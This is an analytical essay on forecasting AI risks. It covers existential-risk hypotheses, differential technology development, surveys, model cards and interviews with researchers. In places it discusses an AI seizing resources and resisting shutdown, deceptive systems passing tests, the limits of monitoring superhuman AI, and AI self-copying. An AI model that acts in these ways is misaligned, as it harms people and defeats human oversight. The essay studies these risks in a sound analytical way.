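Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns a sudden loss of control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and traces it to two claims. The first is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so a very intelligent system needn't have good aims. The second is that many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, people ask an advanced AI to prove a mathematical conjecture, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. This deprives people of resources they need to live, even though the AI isn't hostile to them.

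Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The disruptions are the familiar social risks of AI, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. None of them would be an existential catastrophe alone, but they can make each other worse. For example, people who have stopped trusting the news may ignore their government's instructions during a cyberattack on the power grid.

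In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route to existential catastrophe, without an AI rebellion or a sudden final event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people content. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has one less reason to care what its citizens want. Each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it, even as people collectively lose the power to change course.

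If either account of gradual harm is right, ordinary side effects are part of existential risk. Suppose, as a simple model, that a country can absorb any shock smaller than R, and that the chance of a larger one in any year is e^(−R/10). When R is 100, that chance is about one in 22,000. If the side effects of AI reduce R to 50, it rises to about one in 150, even though shocks are no more frequent. The size of the increase depends heavily on how common very large shocks are. If the chance of a shock larger than R is instead proportional to 1/R², halving R only quadruples the chance.

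Gradual harm also lets people learn from earlier harms before it is too late, which weakens the argument that there will be no second chance. But this only helps if someone notices the pattern, and each harm may look tolerable on its own. By the time the overall trend is clear, people may no longer have the power to reverse it, which is Collingridge's dilemma at the scale of a whole civilisation.

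Forecasters can't yet write a good question about the final collapse, because nobody has worked out how to measure the point at which accumulated harm becomes critical, a problem Kasirzadeh leaves to later work. But they can ask about earlier steps, such as whether taxes on wages will fall below a quarter of a government's revenue by 2035. Such forecasts would be useful even to people who doubt that the process ends in catastrophe.

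Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who think inequality, the erosion of trust and the concentration of power are unlikely to be existential harms. They still consider these harms extremely serious, and more important than a sudden takeover if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, replies that these predictions are also speculative, since nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust. The reply is fair, but survey researchers already measure social trust, which helps in forecasting it.

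### Differential technology development

Some precautions need much less foresight than others. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought governments usually couldn't stop a technology with great commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating machines should come before the machines.

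This requires forecasting which technologies reduce risk relative to others, but not when a disaster will happen or how likely it is. Two forecasters who put the chance of an engineered pandemic this century at 1% and 20% can still agree that better air filters would reduce the danger and that publishing a recipe for a deadlier virus would increase it.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish between safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects; and substitutes, which provide the same benefits with less risk. For AI, a method for detecting deception in a model would be a safety technology, and software that repairs security flaws before criminals find them would be a defensive one. A narrow program that designs medicines might be a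 substitute for a general system that could also design poisons.

Side effects can make even a comparative forecast wrong. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A forecaster who sorted projects by their purpose would have rated this one safe.

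Forecasters may also disagree about whether to speed up or slow down a technology. In 2002, Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help people manage other dangers such as nanotechnology. Many researchers who now worry about AI would rather slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor favour giving defenders powerful AI so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. The AI Futures Project objects that this won't work if both the attackers' and the defenders' AIs secretly have aims of their own. Comparing two technologies can therefore depend on forecasting safety progress, which is hard.

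### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. They don't claim that its effects will be small. They want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, because they doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before people use it.

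Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about speed partly on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because developers struggle to anticipate how complex models will behave in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, from which a hospital learns nothing new. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

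The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious institutions. Its writers cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. They also think the most important users of AI will be AI companies. In 2025, they expected AI to start rapidly improving its own successors within two to ten years.

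The number of doctors who consult a chatbot doesn't measure how much authority they have given it, so the figures don't show how fast AI is taking over important decisions. The point about AI companies is a stronger objection to the case for slow change, because hospitals' caution doesn't protect anyone from an accident inside a company's own laboratory. Slow adoption doesn't protect people from deliberate misuse either, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

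Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail in minor roles before anyone gives them important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, and its owners shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well in these minor roles, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which testers have advantages, such as being able to examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help.

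The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will be so careful. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that its developers had apparently not tested properly. They took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The group agrees that monitoring and other controls can work while AI is near human ability, but not on a system far more capable than the people watching it. It compares this to espionage. The CIA has good computer security but still has to worry about whether its own employees are working for Russia.

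The Grok episode gives each side some support. The company made a careless mistake in public, as the AI Futures Project would expect, and then corrected it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It could correct the mistake because the failure was obvious and didn't stop anyone from switching the system off. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for a case where "we get exactly one chance", and an ordinary product failure can't show how likely that case is.

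### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Bostrom's approach seems to require at least a rough probability of catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the available estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from data on millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

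Narayanan and Kapoor also use the word "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements later ruled this out. By contrast, they think a 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects an unpredictable future, so further observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

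The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also a matter of judgment. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Unknown facts, such as whether a leader is secretly planning an invasion, could change those estimates too. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is harder to forecast, but only by degree.

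The AI Futures Project also compares the argument about speculative risk to the early days of Covid. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a disagreement between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most things don't change that fast. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms proved false, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but objects to treating an uncertain danger as certainly absent.

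Narayanan and Kapoor didn't explicitly recommend that, although their critics read them that way. They want governments to fund research to reduce the uncertainty, which is sensible if research could show the risk to be zero. But governments still have to decide how much to do during that research, whether or not anyone states a probability, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the danger were small.

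### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience because it doesn't depend on a correct forecast. They give the example of computer worms, which spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released patches faster and paid people to report security flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could likewise screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

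By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies would concentrate power and leave society with little protection once the limits failed. In 2026, they argued that freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions could delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly. They also admitted that resilience needs cooperation between many public bodies, which the American government has been bad at organising.

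The AI Futures Project agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, including transparency rules, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, and its writers call the two "maybe 75% allies". But the writers question whether spreading powerful AI widely would make it easier for a government to respond to surprises. They suggest that officials trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also think preparation should start early even if the danger is decades away, and point to antibiotic resistance, where earlier restraint would have helped people today.

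Resilience reduces the need for precise forecasts but doesn't remove it. A health ministry with a limited budget has to choose between protecting hospital computers and stockpiling masks, and its choice depends on whether it expects more cyberattacks or more epidemics. Kapoor and Narayanan make such a forecast themselves when they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended systems that AI-assisted attackers could put at real risk. Preparing to recover would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody able to recover, so the parts of resilience that prevent damage would have to work.

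### When a warning is probably wrong

Anyone who acts on forecasts of rare harms will act on many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new AI products under review would cause serious harm, a base rate of 1%. A panel of forecasters warns about 80% of the harmful products and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
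| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 warnings are right, or about 7.5%. The panel is competent, but harmless products so outnumber harmful ones that even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more wrong warnings than right ones.

It can still make sense to act on such a warning. Let p be the probability of harm after the warning, L the size of the loss, e the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, and c the cost of the precaution. Acting is worthwhile on average when

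p × e × L > c.

Suppose a harmful product would do £100 million of damage, and an extra round of tests would cost £1 million and prevent half of it. After a warning, the tests are worth 0.075 × 0.5 × £100 million, or about £3.7 million, so the company should run them. Without a warning, the probability of harm is only 2 in 893, so the tests are worth about £0.1 million, which is less than they cost. The warning changes the right decision even though it is wrong more than nine times out of ten. Cancelling the product after a warning would be a mistake if it meant giving up £20 million of benefits, because preventing all the damage would be worth only £7.5 million on average.

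A second check can also make a warning more reliable. If another panel with the same error rates reviewed the 107 products independently, about 39% of its warnings would be right. But the two panels together would miss more of the harmful products than the first panel alone. Their errors also may not be independent if they rely on the same evidence.

These figures are assumptions, and nobody has a long enough record of AI warnings to replace them with measured ones. If only one product in 1,000 were harmful, the same panel's warnings would be right less than 1% of the time. For an existential catastrophe, there is no base rate. Experts and superforecasters debated the risks for months in a 2022 tournament and still disagreed widely.

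Existential risks also make L enormous. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth 10^8 lives on average. By this reasoning, almost any warning could justify almost any precaution. The IEET essay compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is so terrible.

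Precautions can also create existential risks. Bostrom warns that surveillance strong enough to stop everyone from misusing a dangerous technology could help a repressive regime stay in power permanently. If a precaution lowers the chance of one existential catastrophe by one in a million and raises the chance of an equally bad one by two in a million, it does more harm than good however large L is. The case for a precaution then depends on whether it reduces the total probability of catastrophe, which can't be determined from the size of L.

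Acting on a weak warning is easiest to justify when the precaution takes little effort, can be reversed and is unlikely to create new dangers. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists did calculations to check, and Bostrom notes that ignition is now known to have been physically impossible. The check was still worthwhile because it took little effort compared with what was at stake. Much stronger evidence would be needed to justify a permanent worldwide ban on AI research.

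### The evidence dilemma

Governments often lose some of their options if they wait for that stronger evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

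This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Evidence about a fast-moving technology may also arrive out of date, because researchers have spent a year studying a system that people no longer use.

LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, argues for preserving "optionality", which means building the capacity to respond to a broad range of possible futures. The argument assumes that there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that the form this will take is highly uncertain, and that government oversight will eventually be needed. A government that accepts these assumptions could hire technical staff and arrange access to companies' test results now, without predicting any specific disaster.

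That weakens the conclusion that precautions must rest on foresight. Some precautions need only very general foresight, but a government needs more specific forecasts to choose among expensive or restrictive measures. For example, it could agree in advance to require stronger safeguards if independent testers find that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. To choose that threshold, it would need a conditional forecast of the harm such a model would do.

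Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend that governments be ready to change course if AI stops behaving like a normal technology. To notice such a change, officials would need dated predictions of normal progress. Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could serve this purpose, though they didn't attach probabilities.

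## Surveys, interviews and documents: what forecasters and developers leave out

Officials who want dated predictions of AI's effects can use only the predictions that somebody has asked for. Forecasters mostly answer questions chosen by a survey's organisers, and many developers describe the risks of their systems only when a form or a conference requires it. The questions and answers give some idea of what each group leaves out.

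### A Delphi study of forecasting priorities

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts what people who forecast AI should study. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, organisers summarise the answers, and the experts then respond to the summary. They invited 32 people, mainly with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. After a first round of open questions, 12 of the 15 rated the resulting research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

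| Research question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which indicators of AI progress are most useful? | 4.10 | 3.89 |
| How can forecasts help to identify and mitigate risks? | 4.04 | 2.88 |
| Should forecasters focus on capabilities or impacts? | 3.42 | 2.69 |
| What new applications and services will AI make possible? | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The experts seem to have thought that using forecasts to address risks was important but hard. They gave predicting new applications one of the lowest feasibility scores in the study, which fits Ganguli and colleagues' argument that uses are harder to predict than general performance.

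The 3.42 for choosing between capabilities and impacts reflects how important the experts thought it was to settle that question, so someone who thought forecasters obviously need both might have given it a low score. The experts also disagreed about it more than about almost anything else, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale.

These averages come from very few people, because not everyone rated every question. Eight experts rated the feasibility of using forecasts against risks, with a standard deviation of 0.99 and therefore a standard error of 0.99/√8 = 0.35. With eight raters, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either way, from 2.1 to 3.7, which includes the overall average of 3.35. The other three scores for the questions about risks and impacts are also statistically indistinguishable from that average. The interval for predicting new applications, 1.8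 to 3.2, lies below the average, but among dozens of scores one or two will look unusual by chance. The calculation also treats the experts as a random sample, which they weren't.

So the study is weak evidence that in 2020 some forecasters knew they had a gap and thought it would be hard to fill. It can't show that forecasters in general cared less about impacts.

### What surveys ask about harm

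Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys from 2006 to 2020 about future AI. They noted that forecasts were most often about some general notion of machine intelligence, which has no agreed measure.

Some organisers did ask about harm. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that their median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That forecast is too broad to help anyone prepare for a particular harm. Mass unemployment and human extinction could both count as bad, and people would have to agree on what "bad" means before they could resolve the forecast.

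The 2023 survey that produced the median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task had much more specific questions about harm. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 participants considered eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. These are the five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Share of participants with substantial or extreme concern |
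|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

The 86% is the share of researchers who were worried, not a probability. People can worry about something because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. A respondent who thinks engineered viruses are unlikely but could kill millions might choose "substantial", and so might someone who is certain that deepfakes will spread and expects them to be a serious nuisance. The survey's organisers acknowledge that their results can't separate the two reasons. Nobody will be able to score these answers in thirty years, because no event would show that a person had been wrong to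 be concerned.

The organisers could have asked two separate questions about each scenario, such as how likely deepfake fraud is to cost American households more than $10 billion in 2030, and how much respondents would pay to prevent a loss of that size. With eleven scenarios, the survey would then take longer and become tiring to complete.

The LEAP panel comes closer to this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes questions with set dates about both capabilities and impacts. One asks whether, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Others in the first three rounds concerned AI's effects on work, science, energy, medicine and business, and its net effect on humanity compared with that of past technologies. *What Experts and Superforecasters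 Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a fourth round on AI research and development, the value and hiring of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres. Many of these subjects have regular statistics, which makes the questions easier to settle, but few people collect statistics on things like dependence on chatbots.

LEAP's organisers treat risk mostly as a separate matter. In the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a team member explained that work on risk "tends to be in self-contained projects", so that the team can recruit people who know a particular danger well, and promised some risk questions in later rounds. That is a sensible reason, since an expert on AI hardware may know little about viruses. But with separate panels, researchers can't check whether the people who expect faster progress also expect more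 harm. A forecaster who wants to combine forecasts of capabilities and harms needs to know how their errors are related.

The team also has a way to collect ideas its own staff haven't had. In one round, it asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question for the next round. The same procedure would work for side effects, but using only the most common answers would leave out a strange effect that a single nurse or teacher has noticed.

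Panelists may already have mentioned some side effects in passing. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations of their forecasts to find out why some expect fast progress and others slow. Researchers could search the same text for harms that no question covered.

### A list of 730 questions

People who set questions for forecasters may also show their priorities when space is not limited. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023) contains about 730 questions written for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that wanted better models of future AI progress. The rough count below uses the list's own headings, with examples in simplified wording.

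| Heading | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and company governance | 232 | 32% | Will the US require leading developers to report their use of computing power by 2030? |
| Capabilities | 186 | 25% | How much computing power will the largest training run use by 2030? |
| Safety and alignment | 80 | 11% | Will any leading developer lack an internal safety team in 2030? |
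| Who leads AI research | 49 | 7% | Will the largest training run in 2028 be American, Chinese or European? |
| Warning signs | 29 | 4% | When will an AI first steal money without instructions to do so? |
| Military uses | 24 | 3% | What share of the US military budget will go to AI and autonomous weapons in 2037? |
| Miscellaneous | 59 | 8% | How fast will the market for romantic chatbots grow from 2024 to 2028? |
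| Other headings | about 75 | 10% | What share of researchers will call AI takeover a serious concern in 2030? |

Some questions about impacts appear under other headings. Eight of the questions under "capabilities" are about how far job openings will fall in occupations such as translation, radiography and call handling. Mathers and colleagues used them as evidence of how fast AI is improving, and gave none of the eight their top mark for importance. Similarly, they included a question about future energy prices because higher prices make training a model more expensive. They could equally have asked how much data centres will add to other people's bills.

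One question about romantic chatbots is how fast their sales will grow, and another is whether they will earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earn $10 billion. Neither covers whether users become lonelier or happier. Few questions cover benefits to users either, though one is whether AI will be able, by 2045, to persuade more than 30% of drug addicts and alcoholics to quit for good.

Many of the questions about harm would be hard to settle. Mathers and colleagues gave five of the warning signs their top mark for importance, but said three of those might be impossible to resolve, including when an AI will first send out copies of itself without instructions. For such cases, they proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would judge the outcome when it could not be determined from published sources.

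The question writers may have left out ordinary side effects on purpose, because their client worried mainly about AI taking over. A list written for a health ministry would probably look very different. Even so, the list shows that people can write hundreds of questions about AI safety, many of them imaginative, and hardly mention how AI affects the people who use it every day.

### What developers write down

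Developers know more than most forecasters about particular systems, and many publish a model card, a document that describes a model, its uses and its limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined every model card on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, as of July 2024. Of the 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations or similar topics. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the template's request for information in place. After the researchers also removed sections that only referred readers to another card, 9,668 cards remained, about 2% of the total.

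Most of what remained was copied, probably because many developers adapt someone else's model and keep its card. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards and 2,863 distinct risks.

Developers described some of these risks very precisely. One warned that a model would be biased "toward anime female characters", and another that a model would perform poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Other warnings are so vague that they could apply to any software, such as that a model "makes mistakes".

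Rao and colleagues then compared three sources. The first was the set of 37,401 risks that developers mentioned, including the copies. The second was the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly by researchers. The third was the AI Incident Database, which contained 869 incidents by January 2025, based on media reports. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the developers' risks and to sort those risks and the incidents into seven categories. For the researchers' risks, they used categories that people had already assigned.

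| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40% together with the next row | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
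| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about faults they could find by testing a model on their own computers, and said little about what other people might do with it. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a video model came no closer to warning of this than saying that the model "outputs realistic faces".

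Researchers wrote far more than developers about fraud and other misuse. Unemployment, inequality, environmental damage and people's loss of control over their own decisions also took up a much larger share of researchers' writing than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers had exaggerated these harms. The only way to find out is to record specific predictions and check them later.

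The percentages are also shares of each group's list, so a low figure doesn't mean the group missed the harm. Someone who lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of fraud has thought of fraud, although it makes up only 10% of the list. Copying distorts the developers' column further, since one popular card can be counted thousands of times. The incidents are skewed too, because a deepfake of a politician is more likely to make the news than a slightly unfair loan decision.

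The gap on malicious use between the researchers' risks (17%) and the incidents (22%) may come partly from how they were sorted, because people sorted the risks and GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' 967 risks, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It put 32 risks (about 3%) under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. Similar errors in sorting the incidents could account for a good part of the gap, though errors in the other direction would partly cancel them. Such errors could not account for the difference between the developers' 4% and the incidents' 22%.

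Developers' reporting didn't clearly improve with time. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. Among the risks that developers did describe, malicious use and privacy became more common, probably because more developers were sharing models that handle images and sound. Misinformation fell to about a third of its earlier share, although it was often in the news in those years.

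### Interviews with researchers

A blank section on a model card doesn't show whether its developer couldn't think of a risk, didn't want to mention one, or never tried to think of one. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked researchers directly, interviewing 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Half were students or recent graduates and half were professors. Nine worked mainly on AI. All did applied research that could lead to products, and nine had already released something to the public.

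All 20 researchers interviewed said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own work. Yet none looked for them as a regular part of a project. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about consequences when a grant application or conference prompted them to, when a colleague happened to raise a concern, or after something had gone wrong. One group released a demo of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The demo received more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researchers spent nights repairing it and answering critics. Another researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a project.

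It is hard to say how common this is, because the researchers weren't chosen at random. Even if they had been, and 14% of all researchers routinely looked ahead, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). "None" is also a little too strong for what the interviewees said. One student's adviser had rejected an idea because people might misuse it, which is exactly the kind of foresight Do and colleagues were looking for, even if nobody had a formal procedure for it.

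Some interviewees said they didn't do more because they lacked a procedure, some because they had little incentive, and some because they thought the task was too difficult. These problems would need different remedies.

### Lack of procedure

Many of the 20 interviewees said they had no method for anticipating a technology's effects on society. They wanted to know when to bring in outside experts, which experts to ask and how much testing is enough before a public release. Brainstorming aids already existed, such as decks of cards with questions about these effects, but none of the interviewees reported using one.

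Several interviewees expected institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human participants at American universities, to catch the wider consequences of research. The boards weren't designed for this, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider effects on society. Much AI research has no human participants, so the boards may never see it.

Sometimes nobody could end up taking responsibility for spotting problems, too. Students relied on their advisers, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had taught students to do this. New professors had nobody to rely on, and one said they felt "incredibly ill-equipped".

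NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, introduced a procedure in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible positive and negative effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements by theme. It examined whether researchers described good or bad consequences, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which gives the size of that sample as 300, extended the work to all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of institution.

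The NeurIPS requirement got researchers to write about harms that developers on Hugging Face rarely mention. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the researchers discussed jobs and the environment as well as bias and privacy. The requirement may not explain all of the difference, because NeurIPS researchers aren't the same people as the hobbyists and companies who write model cards. But the finding suggests that at least some people who build AI can name social side effects when they have to.

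A required statement doesn't guarantee much thought, though. Interviewees told Do and colleagues that researchers write these statements to get a paper accepted, and write them at the end of a project, when it is too late to change the design. One said that most reviewers don't seriously consider the statement when deciding whether to accept a paper. Do and colleagues also cite studies of the statements, which found that researchers seldom said who should prevent the harms they described and, when they did, usually called on others to act.

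NeurIPS later replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which gives researchers more guidance and can be adapted to different papers. A checklist might remind researchers of a harm they had forgotten, but it can also become a formality. Do and colleagues cite earlier work which found that checklists for AI developers were too abstract and easy to ignore, and tended to obscure who was responsible.

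The studies of the 2020 statements appeared in 2021, before most of the research could have had much effect, so they don't show how accurate the statements were as predictions. Mathers and colleagues suggested asking forecasters whether people who work on AI ethics will agree in 2027 that the statements reduced AI's harms. That would measure opinion, and a better test would be to take the most specific statements from 2020 and check which of the predicted consequences happened.

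### Lack of incentive

Hugging Face's template also gives developers a procedure of sorts, but they did not fill in the risk section on more than 50,000 model cards. A developer who shares a free model gains little from filling it in, and any harm will probably fall on strangers, which makes it an externality. Researchers did write impact statements for NeurIPS, because they wanted their papers published.

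The interviewees described the same pressure. Universities reward publications, and looking for side effects takes time away from producing them. A professor who studies how people interact with computers said that AI researchers can start a project and have a paper within three months. Grant applications ask about a project's impact, but one interviewee pointed out that applicants emphasise the benefits because they want the money.

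Researchers who discover a side effect may have no good way to report it. Two interviewees learned of harms only after publishing and wanted to add a note to their papers. They found they would have to either retract the paper or do enough new work for a new paper. Other researchers who read the original paper will not learn about the harms.

Incentives can also make a consequence uncomfortable to think about. Do and colleagues describe a researcher who had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to spy on people. The researcher hadn't anticipated this, but explained that it was "kind of why they were funding us". If the funder wanted that result, it was a side effect only from the researcher's point of view, and the researcher could have predicted it by asking about the funder's plans.

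A few researchers thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. Others expected nobody to misuse their work, because better tools were available. One who worked on language said anyone wanting to produce fake news on a large scale would have used a different model. That may be true of each model separately, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody examines the models that people do misuse.

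### Difficulty

Some consequences may be too hard to predict even with time, money and a good method. The researcher whose demonstration attracted a million hostile inputs said it was "extremely difficult" to know what can go wrong without seeing a system in use. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underestimate fraud and misinformation because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

For fraud, that explanation is only partly convincing. The MIT repository already includes a warning that people use computer-generated faces as false identities, so researchers could imagine the method. They couldn't easily predict which models criminals would choose, how many people they would cheat or how much money they would take. A bank needs those numbers to decide how much to spend on protection, but a developer can write "criminals could use this to impersonate people in video calls" on a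 model card without them.

How difficult a harm is to foresee also depends on who is on the team. One professor's team made something that users found "deeply offensive", and she thought the team had missed the problem because its members were too alike. She now works with more varied teams and involves users in the design. An accessibility researcher said his group had learned a lot from a colleague with a disability. In such cases, the project team lacked knowledge that other people already had before the harm occurred.

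The interviews can't show how much the difficulty of predicting side effects matters overall, because the researchers had rarely made a serious attempt to predict them. Finding out would take an experiment. For example, a university could give some research groups a month of paid time, a structured method and several future users to talk to. It could then ask both these groups and ordinary ones to write down the side effects they expect, and compare the lists with what happens over the next few years. If the groups with more help predicted no more than the others, difficulty would be the most likely explanation. If they predicted much more, the university could remove the paid time or the method to see which had made the difference.

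## Scored forecasts compared with what happened

Hardly anyone has listed the side effects they expect from an AI system and then checked the list years later. But several groups have checked forecasts of AI progress this way, and a few of their questions involved safety, risk or social effects. If harm is harder to predict than capability, forecasters should have done worse on those questions.

### One robustness benchmark

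In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. This is how their forecasts for June 2022 turned out:

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
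| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exams, from secondary school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify images that someone has subtly altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Resistance to altered images is a form of robustness, and improving it is one kind of safety progress. Only the robustness result fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt concluded that capabilities had advanced much faster than forecasters expected, and that robustness had advanced somewhat more slowly than they expected.

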